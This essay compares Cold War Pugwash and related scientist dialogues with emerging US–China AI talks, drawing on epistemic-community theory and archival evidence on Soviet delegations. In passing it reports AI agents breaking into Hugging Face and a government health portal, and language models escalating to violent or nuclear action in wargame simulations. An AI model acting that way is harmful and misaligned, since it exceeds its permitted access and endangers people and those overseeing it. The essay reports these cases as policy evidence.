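# Cold War US–Soviet Scientific Dialogues as Models for US–China AI Talks

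## The Cold War dialogues and the US–China AI talks

From 1957 until the Soviet Union broke up, American and Soviet scientists met regularly outside official channels to talk about nuclear weapons. They exchanged papers, argued about missile defence and, in the 1980s, set up instruments together near the main Soviet test site. Their governments meanwhile signed a few treaties limiting the weapons the scientists had been discussing, and historians still disagree about how much the meetings contributed to the treaties.

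Since 2023, the organisers of several meetings between Chinese and Western AI researchers, including the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), have named the Cold War scientific dialogues as their model. The American and Chinese governments have also begun to talk about AI, though intermittently. Whether the Cold War model suits these talks depends on what the earlier dialogues accomplished, how closely AI resembles nuclear weapons, and how closely the US–China relationship resembles the US–Soviet one.

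### Official and unofficial talks

Diplomats classify such meetings by who attends and whom they speak for. Track I talks are official talks between governments, in which delegates act on instructions and their agreements commit their states. Track II talks are unofficial policy talks between private experts, some of whom have ties to their governments. Track 1.5 talks are also unofficial, but serving officials attend in a private capacity, so a foreign ministry can hear an idea without having proposed or rejected it. The American diplomat Joseph Montville coined the phrase "track two" in 1981, long after the meetings it now describes had begun.

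The labels fit the Soviet side loosely, because a Soviet physicist needed the state's permission to attend a conference abroad. An American professor at the same meeting might have advised a president a month earlier. "Unofficial" therefore means little more than that no participant could commit a government.

### The Cold War meetings

The oldest of these series grew out of the Russell–Einstein Manifesto, which the philosopher Bertrand Russell read to the press in London on 9 July 1955. Its eleven signatories included Albert Einstein, who signed it in the last days of his life. The signatories warned that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race, and they called on scientists to meet and assess the danger together, whatever their politics.

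Twenty-two scientists met in 1957 in the village of Pugwash, Nova Scotia, where the industrialist Cyrus Eaton had a summer house. Seven came from the United States and three from the Soviet Union; the rest included one Chinese physicist, Zhou Peiyuan. They discussed the hazards of radiation, the control of nuclear weapons and the responsibility of scientists, and they agreed to keep meeting. The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs have held private meetings ever since. In 1995 they shared the Nobel Peace Prize with Joseph Rotblat, the physicist who had organised them from the start.

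The Dartmouth conferences began in October 1960 at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. Norman Cousins, the editor of *Saturday Review*, started them with President Eisenhower's encouragement. The participants were public figures, including writers, businessmen and academics. They discussed US–Soviet relations as a whole, whereas Pugwash kept mostly to science and weapons.

By the 1980s some scientists were taking measurements as well as discussing them. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, and the Soviet Academy of Sciences placed seismometers around the nuclear test site near Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, to show that outsiders could monitor underground explosions. In 1989 an American team took a radiation detector aboard a Soviet cruiser in the Black Sea and measured a nuclear-armed cruise missile in its launch tube. Climate modellers in both countries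 also studied nuclear winter, the cooling that smoke from burning cities was predicted to cause in a nuclear war.

### What the governments signed

Much of this talk was about arms control, or agreed limits on the testing, number, type or use of weapons. Arms control falls well short of disarmament, since two states can agree not to explode warheads in the atmosphere while each keeps thousands of them. Any such agreement needs some form of verification, a way for one party to check that another is complying. Otherwise a government has to take its rival's word or do without the agreement. Satellites can photograph missile silos, seismometers can detect underground explosions, and inspectors can be stationed at the gates of missile factories.

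Strategic stability is a condition in which neither side gains by striking first or by building more weapons. It can make a purely defensive weapon look dangerous. Suppose that two countries have 1,000 missiles each, and that a surprise attack by one would destroy 900 of the other's. The surviving 100 could still wreck the attacker's cities, so attacking would make no sense. But if the attacker had enough reliable anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs) to intercept those 100 nuclear missiles, retaliation would fail and a first strike would begin to look survivable. The country without ABMs would then have good reason to build more missiles before that happened. This is why a treaty came to restrict ABMs.

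The treaties that bear on the argument about scientists fall in three years:

| Date | Treaty | What it restricted | How the parties could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 1963 | Partial Test Ban Treaty | All nuclear tests except those underground | Each state's own instruments; no inspections |
| April 1972 | Biological Weapons Convention (opened for signature) | Biological weapons, banned outright | No verification system |
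| May 1972 | ABM Treaty | Interceptors: at first two sites per country, with up to 100 launchers at each | Satellites and other national means, which each side promised not to obstruct |
| December 1987 | Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty | Ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, banned outright | Inspectors on the other side's territory |

Verification grew more intrusive with each agreement except the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 and the 1987 INF Treaty in 2019. The other two agreements remain in force.

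### The official US–China record on AI

Nothing comparable to the Cold War scientific dialogues exists for AI. American and Chinese officials held their first intergovernmental dialogue on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six months after Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed at Woodside, California, that government experts should meet. According to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024), the two sides described their approaches to AI safety, and the Americans complained about the misuse of AI, including by China. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, published by Brookings, called the meeting a mismatch between American technical experts and Chinese political and foreign policy officials. The list of delegations only partly supports this, because China also sent its science and industry ministries and its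 internet regulator, and the two leaders of the American team held policy posts in the White House and the State Department.

In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). The White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024) records Biden's national security adviser telling reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before. It comes closer to arms control than anything earlier in the official record, since it concerns how states may use a weapon. But the readout includes no means of verification, and it is hard to see how satellites or inspectors could check compliance.

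The Geneva talks ended with the change of government in Washington, as did the State Department post whose holder had helped lead the American delegation, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. President Donald Trump and Xi agreed to resume talks when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. China's foreign ministry confirmed the plan for a dialogue between the two governments on 19 May but gave no agenda, as Xinhua reported in *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, wanted the talks to keep powerful models from non-state actors and expected them to begin within four to eight weeks, according to the newsletter aisafetychina's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

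They took about four months. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) briefly reports that Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng discussed AI in New York on 20 September, during economic and trade talks. A spokesman for China's commerce ministry called it the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). So AI returned to the official agenda as part of a trade negotiation, with finance and trade officials leading both teams.

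At the summit in Washington a few days later, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with a meeting by November, and to set up a channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. The White House called the dialogue the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", after Trump's preferred term for AI, and said that both sides had agreed to the wording. China's foreign ministry kept calling it the China–US AI Dialogue, as The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* shows. Some people likened the incident channel to the Cold War "red telephone", but Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had said which incidents it would be used for or what each side would have to tell the other.

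These gaps are partly technical. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA, the US government's broadcaster, that a likely trigger would be an autonomous AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country. This had already happened within the West. Nearly 700 agents built on models from the American company OpenAI had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise, and Australia had reported that an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal. Triolo said each government would first have to make its own companies report such events. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other, and they would probably need technical staff to run the channel. In May, in one of the essays that aisafetychina collected, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University had described the underlying danger that a rival might mistake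 a malfunction for a deliberate attack. She considered a sweeping framework unrealistic and proposed technical exchanges on safety evaluation, joint scenario exercises and work on shared terminology. Scientists could do much of this work in unofficial meetings.

Expectations for the next meeting, around the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 18–19 November 2026, were modest but fairly specific. On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026). Six days later the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, and two Chinese ministries objected.

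Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day, Trump announced that they would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that he gave no details of what these would be or when they would be negotiated. Bessent told a television interviewer that the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement, as The Straits Times reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

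If Bessent's account is right, the understanding goes well beyond the Lima statement, because it covers major military action in general and not only nuclear weapons. The evidence for it is much weaker, however. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included it, whereas the Lima sentence appears in an official readout. Trump also rejected any form of "globalist regulation" of the technology at the same summit. Neither KJZZ nor VOA mentions a session of the new dialogue or the exchange of testing methods that Bessent had forecast. The presidents expect to meet again in Miami in December.

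Xi and Trump used Cold War language in Shenzhen. They agreed to draw up an action plan for a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The Chinese scholars whom Global Times interviewed applied "strategic stability" to trade and Taiwan, using the term far more loosely than nuclear strategists did. The two leaders and Vladimir Putin also reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", as Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) reports. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had issued that sentence in Geneva in 1985, and two years later they signed a treaty that provided for inspections. Few people expect AI talks to lead to a similar treaty soon. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Kyle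 Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", in comments carried by The Straits Times.

Some observers doubt that talks are harmless in themselves. Kuo Yu-jen, who directs a research institute in Taiwan, said after Shenzhen that Xi had achieved his aim of dragging things out and keeping the talks going (*As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand*, 2026). American critics said much the same of the Soviet Union and its scientists.

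### Three accounts of the precedent

People who cite the Cold War dialogues to argue for or against AI talks usually rely on one of three accounts of what the dialogues did. In the first, scientists whose shared expertise leads them to agree across a political divide about a danger and its remedy can change what their leaders want and think possible. In the second, dialogue helps the adversary, because a closed state chooses who attends, tells them what to say and collects what they learn, while the open society gets little in return. In the third, leaders decide for their own reasons, and scientists help only when a leader is already willing to listen to them.

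## The view that scientists' shared knowledge moves governments

People who credit scientists with changing policy usually start from what leaders do not know. A president offered a new weapon may not know whether building it would make the country safer, and therefore whether it serves the national interest. He needs advisers to explain what the weapon does and how a rival is likely to respond. If advisers in two rival countries give the same explanation, their governments may come to have compatible goals even while they remain hostile.

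In his *Introduction* to a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, the political scientist Peter Haas (1992) turned this idea into a theory of how states come to cooperate.

### What counts as an epistemic community

Haas called such advisers an epistemic community: a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a field and an authoritative claim to knowledge that bears on policy. Its members share four things:

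- values, which give them a reason to act;
- causal beliefs, meaning an account of what produces the problem and so of which policies would help;
- tests of validity, or agreed criteria for deciding which evidence and arguments are sound;
- a policy enterprise, meaning a set of practices that they direct at particular problems, presumably because they think people will be better off as a result.

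Most groups of experts lack at least one of these. Economists share methods and knowledge but not values, so Haas classed economists as a whole as a profession, though the followers of Keynes might be an epistemic community. A lobby has values and a policy aim but does not need to agree on causes. Haas argued that an epistemic community would withdraw from the policy debate if new findings undermined its causal beliefs, whereas a lobby would carry on. In the international argument over whaling, he counted whale biologists as an epistemic community, and whaling managers and environmental campaigners as interest groups.

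By this standard, AI researchers in general are a profession. Some of them believe that loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system, is a serious danger that governments should prevent. This smaller group could form an epistemic community if its members also agreed on what causes the danger and how to test for it. Haas's theory is about the influence of expert advice, not its correctness, so it also covers experts who agree with each other but are mistaken.

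### From uncertainty to policy

The process begins when leaders face a problem whose outcome depends heavily on other states' actions and whose consequences they can only partly estimate. Haas's examples include avoiding nuclear destruction. Spies can report on a rival's intentions, but leaders also need to understand the physical or social processes involved. They may not notice how little they understand until a crisis or a failed policy disrupts their habits.

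Leaders then turn to experts, who explain causes and effects and point out how one problem bears on another. This may change what a government takes its interests to be. The experts also narrow the choice of policies by showing that some would not work, though politicians still make the final decision. Haas allowed that leaders often consult experts merely to justify a decision they have already made, but he thought such experts could still steer the policy in a direction the leaders had not planned.

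Finally, the experts take posts in ministries, advisory bodies and international secretariats, where their way of describing the problem becomes routine. Haas thought that cooperation established this way could continue after the balance of power that first favoured it had shifted.

The experts' ideas can cross borders in two ways. A government that has adopted the ideas may press them on other governments, or the experts may form a transnational community through conferences, journals and joint research. Haas expected a transnational community to have a stronger and more lasting influence than a national one.

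Shared knowledge does not guarantee cooperation, because the experts may conclude that cooperation is not worthwhile. Haas cited negotiations over international commodity arrangements, in which new knowledge led to a consensus that the parties would make no joint gains, and the attempt to coordinate policy then collapsed.

### Arms control as the model case

In *The emergence of cooperation*, from the same special issue, Emanuel Adler (1992) applied the theory to nuclear arms control. No leader had experienced a nuclear war between two nuclear powers, so leaders based their expectations of such a war, and of attempts to control it, on theories and abstract models. Adler argued that an American epistemic community had supplied these theories and models.

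The community began in the United States. In the late 1950s and early 1960s, strategists at universities and at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked largely for the US Air Force, developed the idea that enemies could share an interest in limiting certain weapons. Some were physicists, but the economist Thomas Schelling was among the most influential. Their aim was strategic stability, and much of their reasoning concerned incentives more than the weapons themselves.

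American officials then chose this theory over alternatives that included general disarmament and nuclear superiority. Members of the community advised or joined the Kennedy administration, and in 1961 the United States founded the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. The ideas reached Soviet scientists and officials through Pugwash and other contacts, and in Adler's account they became part of the ABM Treaty of 1972.

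According to Adler, the Americans who went to Pugwash in the 1960s brought a theory they had already debated at home and that parts of their own government had accepted. Organisers who bring Chinese and Western scientists together to work out a common position on AI reverse that order by trying to build the transnational community first. That may work, but Adler's case gives little reason to expect it.

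### New ideas and trust

Unofficial talks might help by giving a government a new policy idea or by building trust. Suppose a Soviet physicist hears an American argue against missile defences at a conference. He may be persuaded and repeat the argument in Moscow, where officials who had favoured missile defence change their minds. Or he may remain unconvinced but decide that the American is honest and well connected, and report that Washington would probably keep an agreement if it signed one.

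If the meetings influence governments through new ideas, a government's position should change in substance afterwards, and historians should be able to trace the new arguments back to the meetings. For this to happen, the participants must learn something they would not have learned anyway, officials must hear about it, and the officials must then adopt it. But a single conversation could be enough, and an idea can last after the friendship between the participants who shared it has ended.

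If the dialogues work by building trust, each government may want the same things as before but should become more confident that the other will comply. It might, for example, accept weaker guarantees or ask for an explanation before assuming the worst. This effect depends on the same people meeting repeatedly, so it should fade as they retire or fall out of favour at home.

Haas's theory is mostly about ideas rather than trust. Trust can grow between people who have no shared understanding of the problem, although people tend to listen more carefully to arguments from someone they trust. For AI, shared ideas might lead a Chinese ministry to adopt a method of testing models that its scientists had learned about from Americans. Trust might lead the same ministry to believe an American report that a cyberattack had been an accident.

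### Objections to the theory

Scholars can easily find cases that fit this view, because anyone who starts from a treaty and looks for experts who recommended it will nearly always find some. They seldom study the experts whose advice governments ignored. In *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, Cross (2013) complained that the concept of epistemic communities had hardly developed since the 1992 volume and that most research had focused narrowly on groups of scientists, one case at a time.

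Haas's contributors took some precautions against this. They compared policymakers' beliefs over time, and compared countries where the experts were active with countries where they were not. To show the theory's limits, they also included John Ikenberry's study of the economists who helped plan the Anglo-American economic settlement after the Second World War. Ikenberry found that experts could agree only on matters removed from political conflict. A later thesis, *Hard Problems, Soft Answers*, applied the theory to American–Russian nuclear programmes of the 1990s, many of which eventually faltered despite the network of scientists and strategists behind them.

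These replies partly answer the objection. Adler's article is valuable because one carefully traced success can show that experts are able to change a government's policy. But a single case cannot show how often they succeed, which a foundation deciding whether to fund an AI dialogue would most want to know.

A second difficulty is that knowledge and interest are hard to tell apart. Leaders may listen only to experts who recommend what they already want, and some of Haas's own contributors assumed that leaders normally behave this way. Experts have interests too, since funding and career prospects influence what they study. Haas answered that experts do not always give in to such pressures. Atmospheric scientists employed by a company, for example, stood by their beliefs about the ozone layer even though these conflicted with the company's immediate economic needs. He added that leaders who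 are truly uncertain cannot choose advisers by self-interest, because they do not know which policy would serve it.

The ozone example is good and relevant to AI, where many leading scientists work for companies. The argument from uncertainty is weaker. A leader who has already decided still has good reason to appear to consult, so records of the consultation may not show whether he was ever uncertain. Haas acknowledged that earlier studies had found scientists' influence on American policy and regulation to be slight and short-lived. When experts disagreed, politics tended to decide the outcome.

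Critics who think that powerful states do as they please can draw support from Haas, who conceded that experts' influence remains "conditioned and bounded by international and national structural realities". He also noted that states had reacted differently to the same expert evidence, citing among other cases a study of how Britain and the United States assessed the cancer risk of the pesticides aldrin and dieldrin. He defended his view by arguing that structure leaves governments some freedom, and that theories of power are little help in predicting what an agreement will contain. This seems right, but it narrows the claim. Experts may well help to decide which weapons a treaty limits once both sides are willing to have one. It is harder to tell whether their arguments can also make governments willing, and Adler's case helps to answer that only if Soviet leaders would otherwise have refused.

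### Carrying the argument over to AI

People concerned about AI have used both the theory and the example. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum recommending Adler's article compared his strategists to the effective altruism movement, many of whose members work on AI risk. A commenter there had already drawn lessons from Adler's work for governing military AI.

In *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, Nathan Gardels presents IDAIS as the heir to Pugwash. He credits Pugwash with influence on the test ban, the ABM Treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the conventions on chemical and biological weapons, a much longer list than Adler's. He argues that commercial and national rivalry has put AI in the hands of "the most ambitious and least cautious", and that only disinterested scientists who know the technology from the inside have a chance of correcting this. Gardels co-founded the institute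 that hosted the IDAIS meeting he was describing, so he is not a detached observer. The group also included a former president of Baidu, one of China's largest technology companies, which makes "disinterested" a questionable description.

Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024) makes a more guarded case. It argues that exchanges between scientists can make discussion of AI safety less political, partly because scientists are more comfortable admitting uncertainty than politicians are. Its main example is the interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, to which scientists from 30 countries, including China, contributed. But it warns that some scientists have political biases and that governments can use supposedly independent experts for their own ends.

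Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, want AI researchers to help lead arms control research. They cite an experiment in which five language models played the military and foreign policy leaders of rival countries. All five escalated the conflict, and most took violent or nuclear action at least occasionally. A second team got similar results with twelve newer models. Such findings might convince a general who wanted an AI adviser for its speed that it would make a crisis more dangerous, and he might then prefer that his rival not have one either. Haas thought expertise could change a government's interests in this way. But the findings come from simulations with models that companies have since replaced, so a sceptical general could reasonably ask for better evidence.

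The argument from epistemic communities to AI talks has five premises:

1. American and Chinese leaders do not know what advanced AI will do, and are therefore unsure what they should want. This is plausible for loss of control, which no government has experienced on a catastrophic scale. It is less plausible for economic and military advantage, which both governments already pursue with some confidence.
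2. Scientists in both countries share an account of the danger and agree on how to test it. This needs evidence. Chatham House found no global consensus on what AI safety means or how to measure it, and the IDAIS scientists themselves stated in Venice that the science needed to control advanced AI did not yet exist.
3. Their account implies that both countries would gain from accepting limits. This needs evidence too, as the commodity negotiations show. Scientists who agreed that AI was dangerous could still conclude that their own country had better build it first.
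4. The scientists can reach the people who make the decisions. Whether they can depends on who attends, and ministers are only some of the people they would have to persuade, since private companies build most frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day.
5. Leaders will act on the advice even when it costs them an advantage. The Cold War record has to bear most of the weight here. It would need to include at least one case in which a government gave something up because of what scientists had told it, and would not have done so otherwise.

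Talks could build trust between two governments even if they disagreed about how dangerous AI is. Fujimoto and Benz concede that it may be too early for AI arms control, and they point to Cold War confidence-building measures, which reduced risk through openness and cooperation without limiting any weapons. The governments could, for example, warn each other about accidents. Each would still need a reason to believe the other's warnings, and scientists who had met for years might be able to provide one.

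## The view that the dialogues served Soviet propaganda and intelligence

American critics of Pugwash argued almost from the start that a hostile government might also want scientists to trust each other. If an American physicist came to trust a Soviet colleague who was acting on orders, they argued, Moscow would gain a sympathetic voice in Washington.

The best-known attack came from Thomas Dodd, a Democratic senator from Connecticut. In May 1961 the Senate Internal Security Subcommittee released a staff analysis under his name that denounced the Pugwash conferences as "communist conclaves" and the Americans who attended them as dupes. It described the Communist scientists as captives of a rigid dogma, and claimed that Western scientists had argued with them but had been unable to compete. The historian Paul Rubinson points out that Dodd's evidence consisted of favourable articles about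 Pugwash in left-wing publications such as *The Daily Worker*.

Historians have since found better evidence, and some of it supports Dodd. Kraft and Sachse's *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs* (2020) introduces a collection that contains much of this evidence. The evidence bears on three accusations: that Soviet delegates spoke for the state while Western ones spoke for themselves, that the meetings helped Soviet intelligence gather secrets and recruit agents, and that the meetings lent respectability to a government that broke its word and persecuted its own scientists.

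### Delegates with instructions

The Communist Party leadership approved the whole Soviet delegation to the first conference in 1957. It consisted of three scientists and a translator, Vladimir Pavlichenko, who also monitored the meeting for the KGB. Before the second conference, at Lac Beauport in Quebec in 1958, the delegates received twelve pages of directives, which Fabian Lüscher found in the archives of the Soviet Academy of Sciences. The delegates were to link the launch of Sputnik to the danger of nuclear war, call for an end to testing, and maintain that civilian nuclear installations were harmless. At Kitzbühel in Austria later that year, they were to publicise Soviet scientific achievements and have the conference condemn American and British intervention in the Middle East.

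The directive for the 1959 conference at Baden, near Vienna, is more damaging. The Americans and British doubted that the proposed controls could reliably detect nuclear tests underground or at high altitude, and the Academy told its delegates to "dismantle the unjustified objections". But scientists can settle by measurement whether an instrument can detect an explosion. Haas's theory requires experts who share tests of validity, and a delegate cannot apply those tests honestly if his government has already told him the answer.

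Western delegates had far more freedom to disagree with their governments, and many attacked American policy in Vietnam. Aleksandr Topchiev, the chemist who led the early Soviet delegations, was more careful. When Bertrand Russell asked him in Wales in October 1956 about the uprising in Hungary, Topchiev said it was hard to give a correct account because no Soviet newspapers were available there and the English ones contradicted each other.

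The American physicist Victor Weisskopf, who took part in Pugwash, agreed that the Soviet delegates always represented their government. He thought this was mostly an advantage, because a delegate close to the leadership could carry a message to it. A Soviet scientist who could speak freely would probably have had less access to Khrushchev.

At Lac Beauport, the physicist Leo Szilard proposed that ten to fifteen American and Soviet scientists meet unofficially to discuss disarmament. The archives show that Topchiev took the idea home and won the support of the minister in charge of the Soviet nuclear programme and of its scientific head, Igor Kurchatov. The three men wrote to Khrushchev in June 1958, and the Party leadership approved the plan that month. The meeting took place in Moscow in late 1960 and led to a regular Soviet–American study group on disarmament.

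Soviet participants could pass on an American argument without endorsing it. In 1959 Topchiev forwarded a paper in which Szilard defended a balance of nuclear terror. He told the Central Committee that it amounted to a "cynical price list" of cities that each side could destroy. He also advised against printing it in the Soviet press, since the editors would have to attack it and might offend a useful contact. Khrushchev did not answer the accompanying letter. The Soviet leadership disliked the argument, and no change of policy followed.

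Soviet delegates who wanted permission to travel again had to show in their reports that they had followed orders, so they had reason to exaggerate both their obedience and their quarrels with the Americans. The public statement from the 1960 conference in Moscow described the discussions as cordial and constructive, while the Soviet delegation's internal report described American accusations from the beginning and named the biochemist Paul Doty as repeatedly provoking disputes. Even allowing for exaggeration, the internal report is hard to reconcile with Dodd's portrayal of the Americans as unable to hold their own.

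The charge that Soviet delegates spoke for the state is therefore largely correct. Lüscher adds that they were also loyal to their profession and had some room to pursue their own aims, but they had to show the Party that the meetings were useful to it.

### Western governments and their own delegates

Western delegations were more independent of their governments than Soviet ones, but by less than the critics claimed. The British government at first regarded Pugwash as a Communist front. In 1959, still unsure about it, the government asked John Cockcroft of the Atomic Energy Authority to assemble a scientifically strong and politically reliable team for Moscow. By 1962 the Foreign Office supported the conferences, and according to Sachse it tried to influence who joined the British delegation and what they would say.

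The following year the Foreign Office wanted to know which Americans would attend the conference in Dubrovnik, and whether Washington planned to plant official views there. The British embassy reported that American officials were relaxed about the meeting but hoped the scientists would drop disarmament in favour of safer subjects, such as helping poor countries to develop. This is evidence of an attempt to steer the conference, although a mild one compared with twelve pages of directives.

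American delegates also reported to their government. Jerome Wiesner, an electronics expert who sat on President Eisenhower's science advisory committee, briefed the committee and the president after Lac Beauport. After the Moscow conference, he told State Department officials that the Soviets were willing to work with Kennedy on a test ban. Such reports do not necessarily mean that the government told delegates what to say, and Rubinson rejects the accusation, common on the European left, that the American government and the CIA controlled the US Pugwash group.

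### Leaks and recruitment

Scientists at an arms control conference could give away secrets unintentionally. A scientist who explained why a proposed inspection system would fail might reveal how well his country's instruments worked. An intelligence officer could also learn over dinner which foreign scientists were short of money, resentful or politically sympathetic, and approach them later.

Pavlichenko's presence proves that the KGB was interested in the meetings, but not that it obtained a secret or recruited anyone. Lüscher's account of the early Soviet group describes no such case, but this is weak evidence of innocence because a successful recruitment would be unlikely to appear in the Academy's files. Lüscher says that little evidence survives of informal conversations at the conferences, where a leak would have been most likely. Many other relevant records remain classified, as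 Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018) note in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*, and the accusation remains unproven.

The meetings could not serve their purpose without some intelligence gathering. When Topchiev reported Szilard's views on deterrence, he was telling Moscow how an American strategist reasoned, as Szilard wanted him to. Wiesner brought back similar information. In a 1987 letter, he said that the relationships he formed at Pugwash had been very important to his efforts to get a test ban. A fair assessment of the risk would need to compare what each side learned, and the surviving records do not allow this.

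### Respectability

The evidence that the Soviet government used Pugwash for propaganda is strong. In August 1957 the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, urged the Party to exploit scientists' growing movement against nuclear tests. The Central Committee ordered a press campaign, and within about a month more than 2,000 scientists and scholars had gathered in Moscow to support a ban. Soviet newspapers presented Pugwash as agreeing with the Party. When Topchiev proposed a conference in Moscow, he told the Central Committee it would be "politically advantageous for us".

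Some of the founders also had Communist connections. Frédéric Joliot-Curie, the French physicist who helped Russell prepare the manifesto, led the World Federation of Scientific Workers and the World Peace Council, a Soviet-backed body that campaigned for disarmament. Kraft and colleagues describe the federation as Communist-led and opposed to American but not Soviet nuclear weapons. Two more of the first conference's organisers, Cecil Powell and Eric Burhop, held senior positions in the federation.

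Russell, a firm anti-Communist, insisted on keeping the conference separate from the federation. Burhop stepped back because he feared that his politics would damage Pugwash, and the organisers later broke with Cyrus Eaton, whose friendliness towards Moscow had become an embarrassment. Kraft and Sachse add that senior British and American members tried to invite Western scientists from across the political spectrum. In 1960 the organisers also agreed that nobody should issue publicity without consulting their committee. These precautions limited what Moscow could gain in the West but had no effect on the Soviet press. Their drawback was that a private conference could do little to persuade the younger scientists still designing weapons.

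Critics could also point to broken promises. Khrushchev announced a halt to Soviet tests in March 1958 and resumed testing that September, ten days after Pugwash held a press conference in Vienna. This proves little about Soviet bad faith, because the United States and Britain had kept testing in the meantime. A more serious case came after all three countries stopped testing in November 1958. The Soviet Union broke that pause in September 1961, less than a year after the friendly conference in Moscow. During the Senate hearings of 1963, conservative senators accused the Soviet scientists of lying to Wiesner in Moscow while their country was preparing new tests.

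The scientists may not have known of such plans. But a delegate's sincerity has limited value if his government can keep him ignorant or change its policy. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, gave the senators a better answer when he said the test ban treaty did not rest on trust. Each country could check the other's compliance with its own instruments. The Biological Weapons Convention had no verification system, and the Soviet Union secretly violated it on a vast scale.

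The treatment of Andrei Sakharov is harder for defenders of the dialogues to answer. Sakharov had helped to design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, and Lüscher gives him part of the credit for the moratorium of March 1958. In 1973, after he had begun to criticise the government openly, forty members of the Academy of Sciences signed a letter in *Pravda* denouncing him. In January 1980 the government banished him without trial to Gorky, a city closed to foreigners, where he remained for almost seven years. The Academy also ran the Soviet Pugwash group, so Western scientists who met its delegates were dealing with an institution whose leading members had joined in persecuting a colleague.

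Scientists could respond by withdrawing some of their cooperation, as the US National Academy of Sciences did in 1980 when it suspended its joint seminars with the Soviet Academy, but this did not free Sakharov. From Gorky he continued to argue for nuclear arms control, notably in a 1983 open letter to the American physicist Sidney Drell, so it is far from obvious that boycotting arms control talks would have served his aims. But Western participants still owed him public support, and the rule that the talks stay private gave them an easy excuse to stay silent.

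According to Kraft and colleagues, Soviet attempts to influence debate through propaganda about peace and arms control are well documented, but their effect on Western policy is unclear. The accusation of Communist sympathy had a more visible effect. In 1964 a State Department official advised against a presidential message to Pugwash, citing criticism in Congress, and the White House sent none.

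### The charge against China

Critics of AI agreements with China now make a similar case. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, a paper for the National Institute for Public Policy, a defence think tank in Virginia, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that Beijing wants such agreements for two reasons. They say it intends to cheat, with the Communist Party making sure that Chinese companies did not obey a treaty that would legally bind American ones. They add that because China is behind in advanced models and chips, it would gain from any rule that slowed the leader.

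They draw their precedents from Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and from the Soviet record on arms control. They also argue that a country that cheats comes to understand the banned weapons better than one that complies. AI would be especially hard to police, in their view, because the same model can draft a legal brief, a fraudulent email or a protein design without any change an inspector could see. According to the paper, the AI model Claude largely wrote the section containing this argument, and the authors then edited it. They want the United States and its allies to deny China chips, manufacturing tools, cloud computing and expertise instead.

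A country that is behind has reason to want limits even if it intends to comply with them, so China's lag in AI is not evidence that it plans to cheat. To argue that it does, Dodge and Hochberg rely mainly on China's conduct in trade and the past conduct of other governments. They quote no Chinese official who admits to such a plan. They also cite a Chinese state-sponsored hacking campaign that used an American AI model. The campaign is good evidence of hostility, but the United States and the Soviet Union spied on each other throughout the Cold War and still kept some of their agreements.

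A more relevant precedent is Xi's 2015 promise that China would not conduct or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets by computer for commercial gain. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat who now works on AI safety, calls that agreement short-lived and unenforceable, partly because neither side trusted the other to judge intent. This supports Dodge and Hochberg's strongest point, that an agreement nobody can check favours the party more willing to break it. If compliance with an AI agreement could be checked, Beijing's motives would matter much less, just as Soviet motives mattered much less in 1963.

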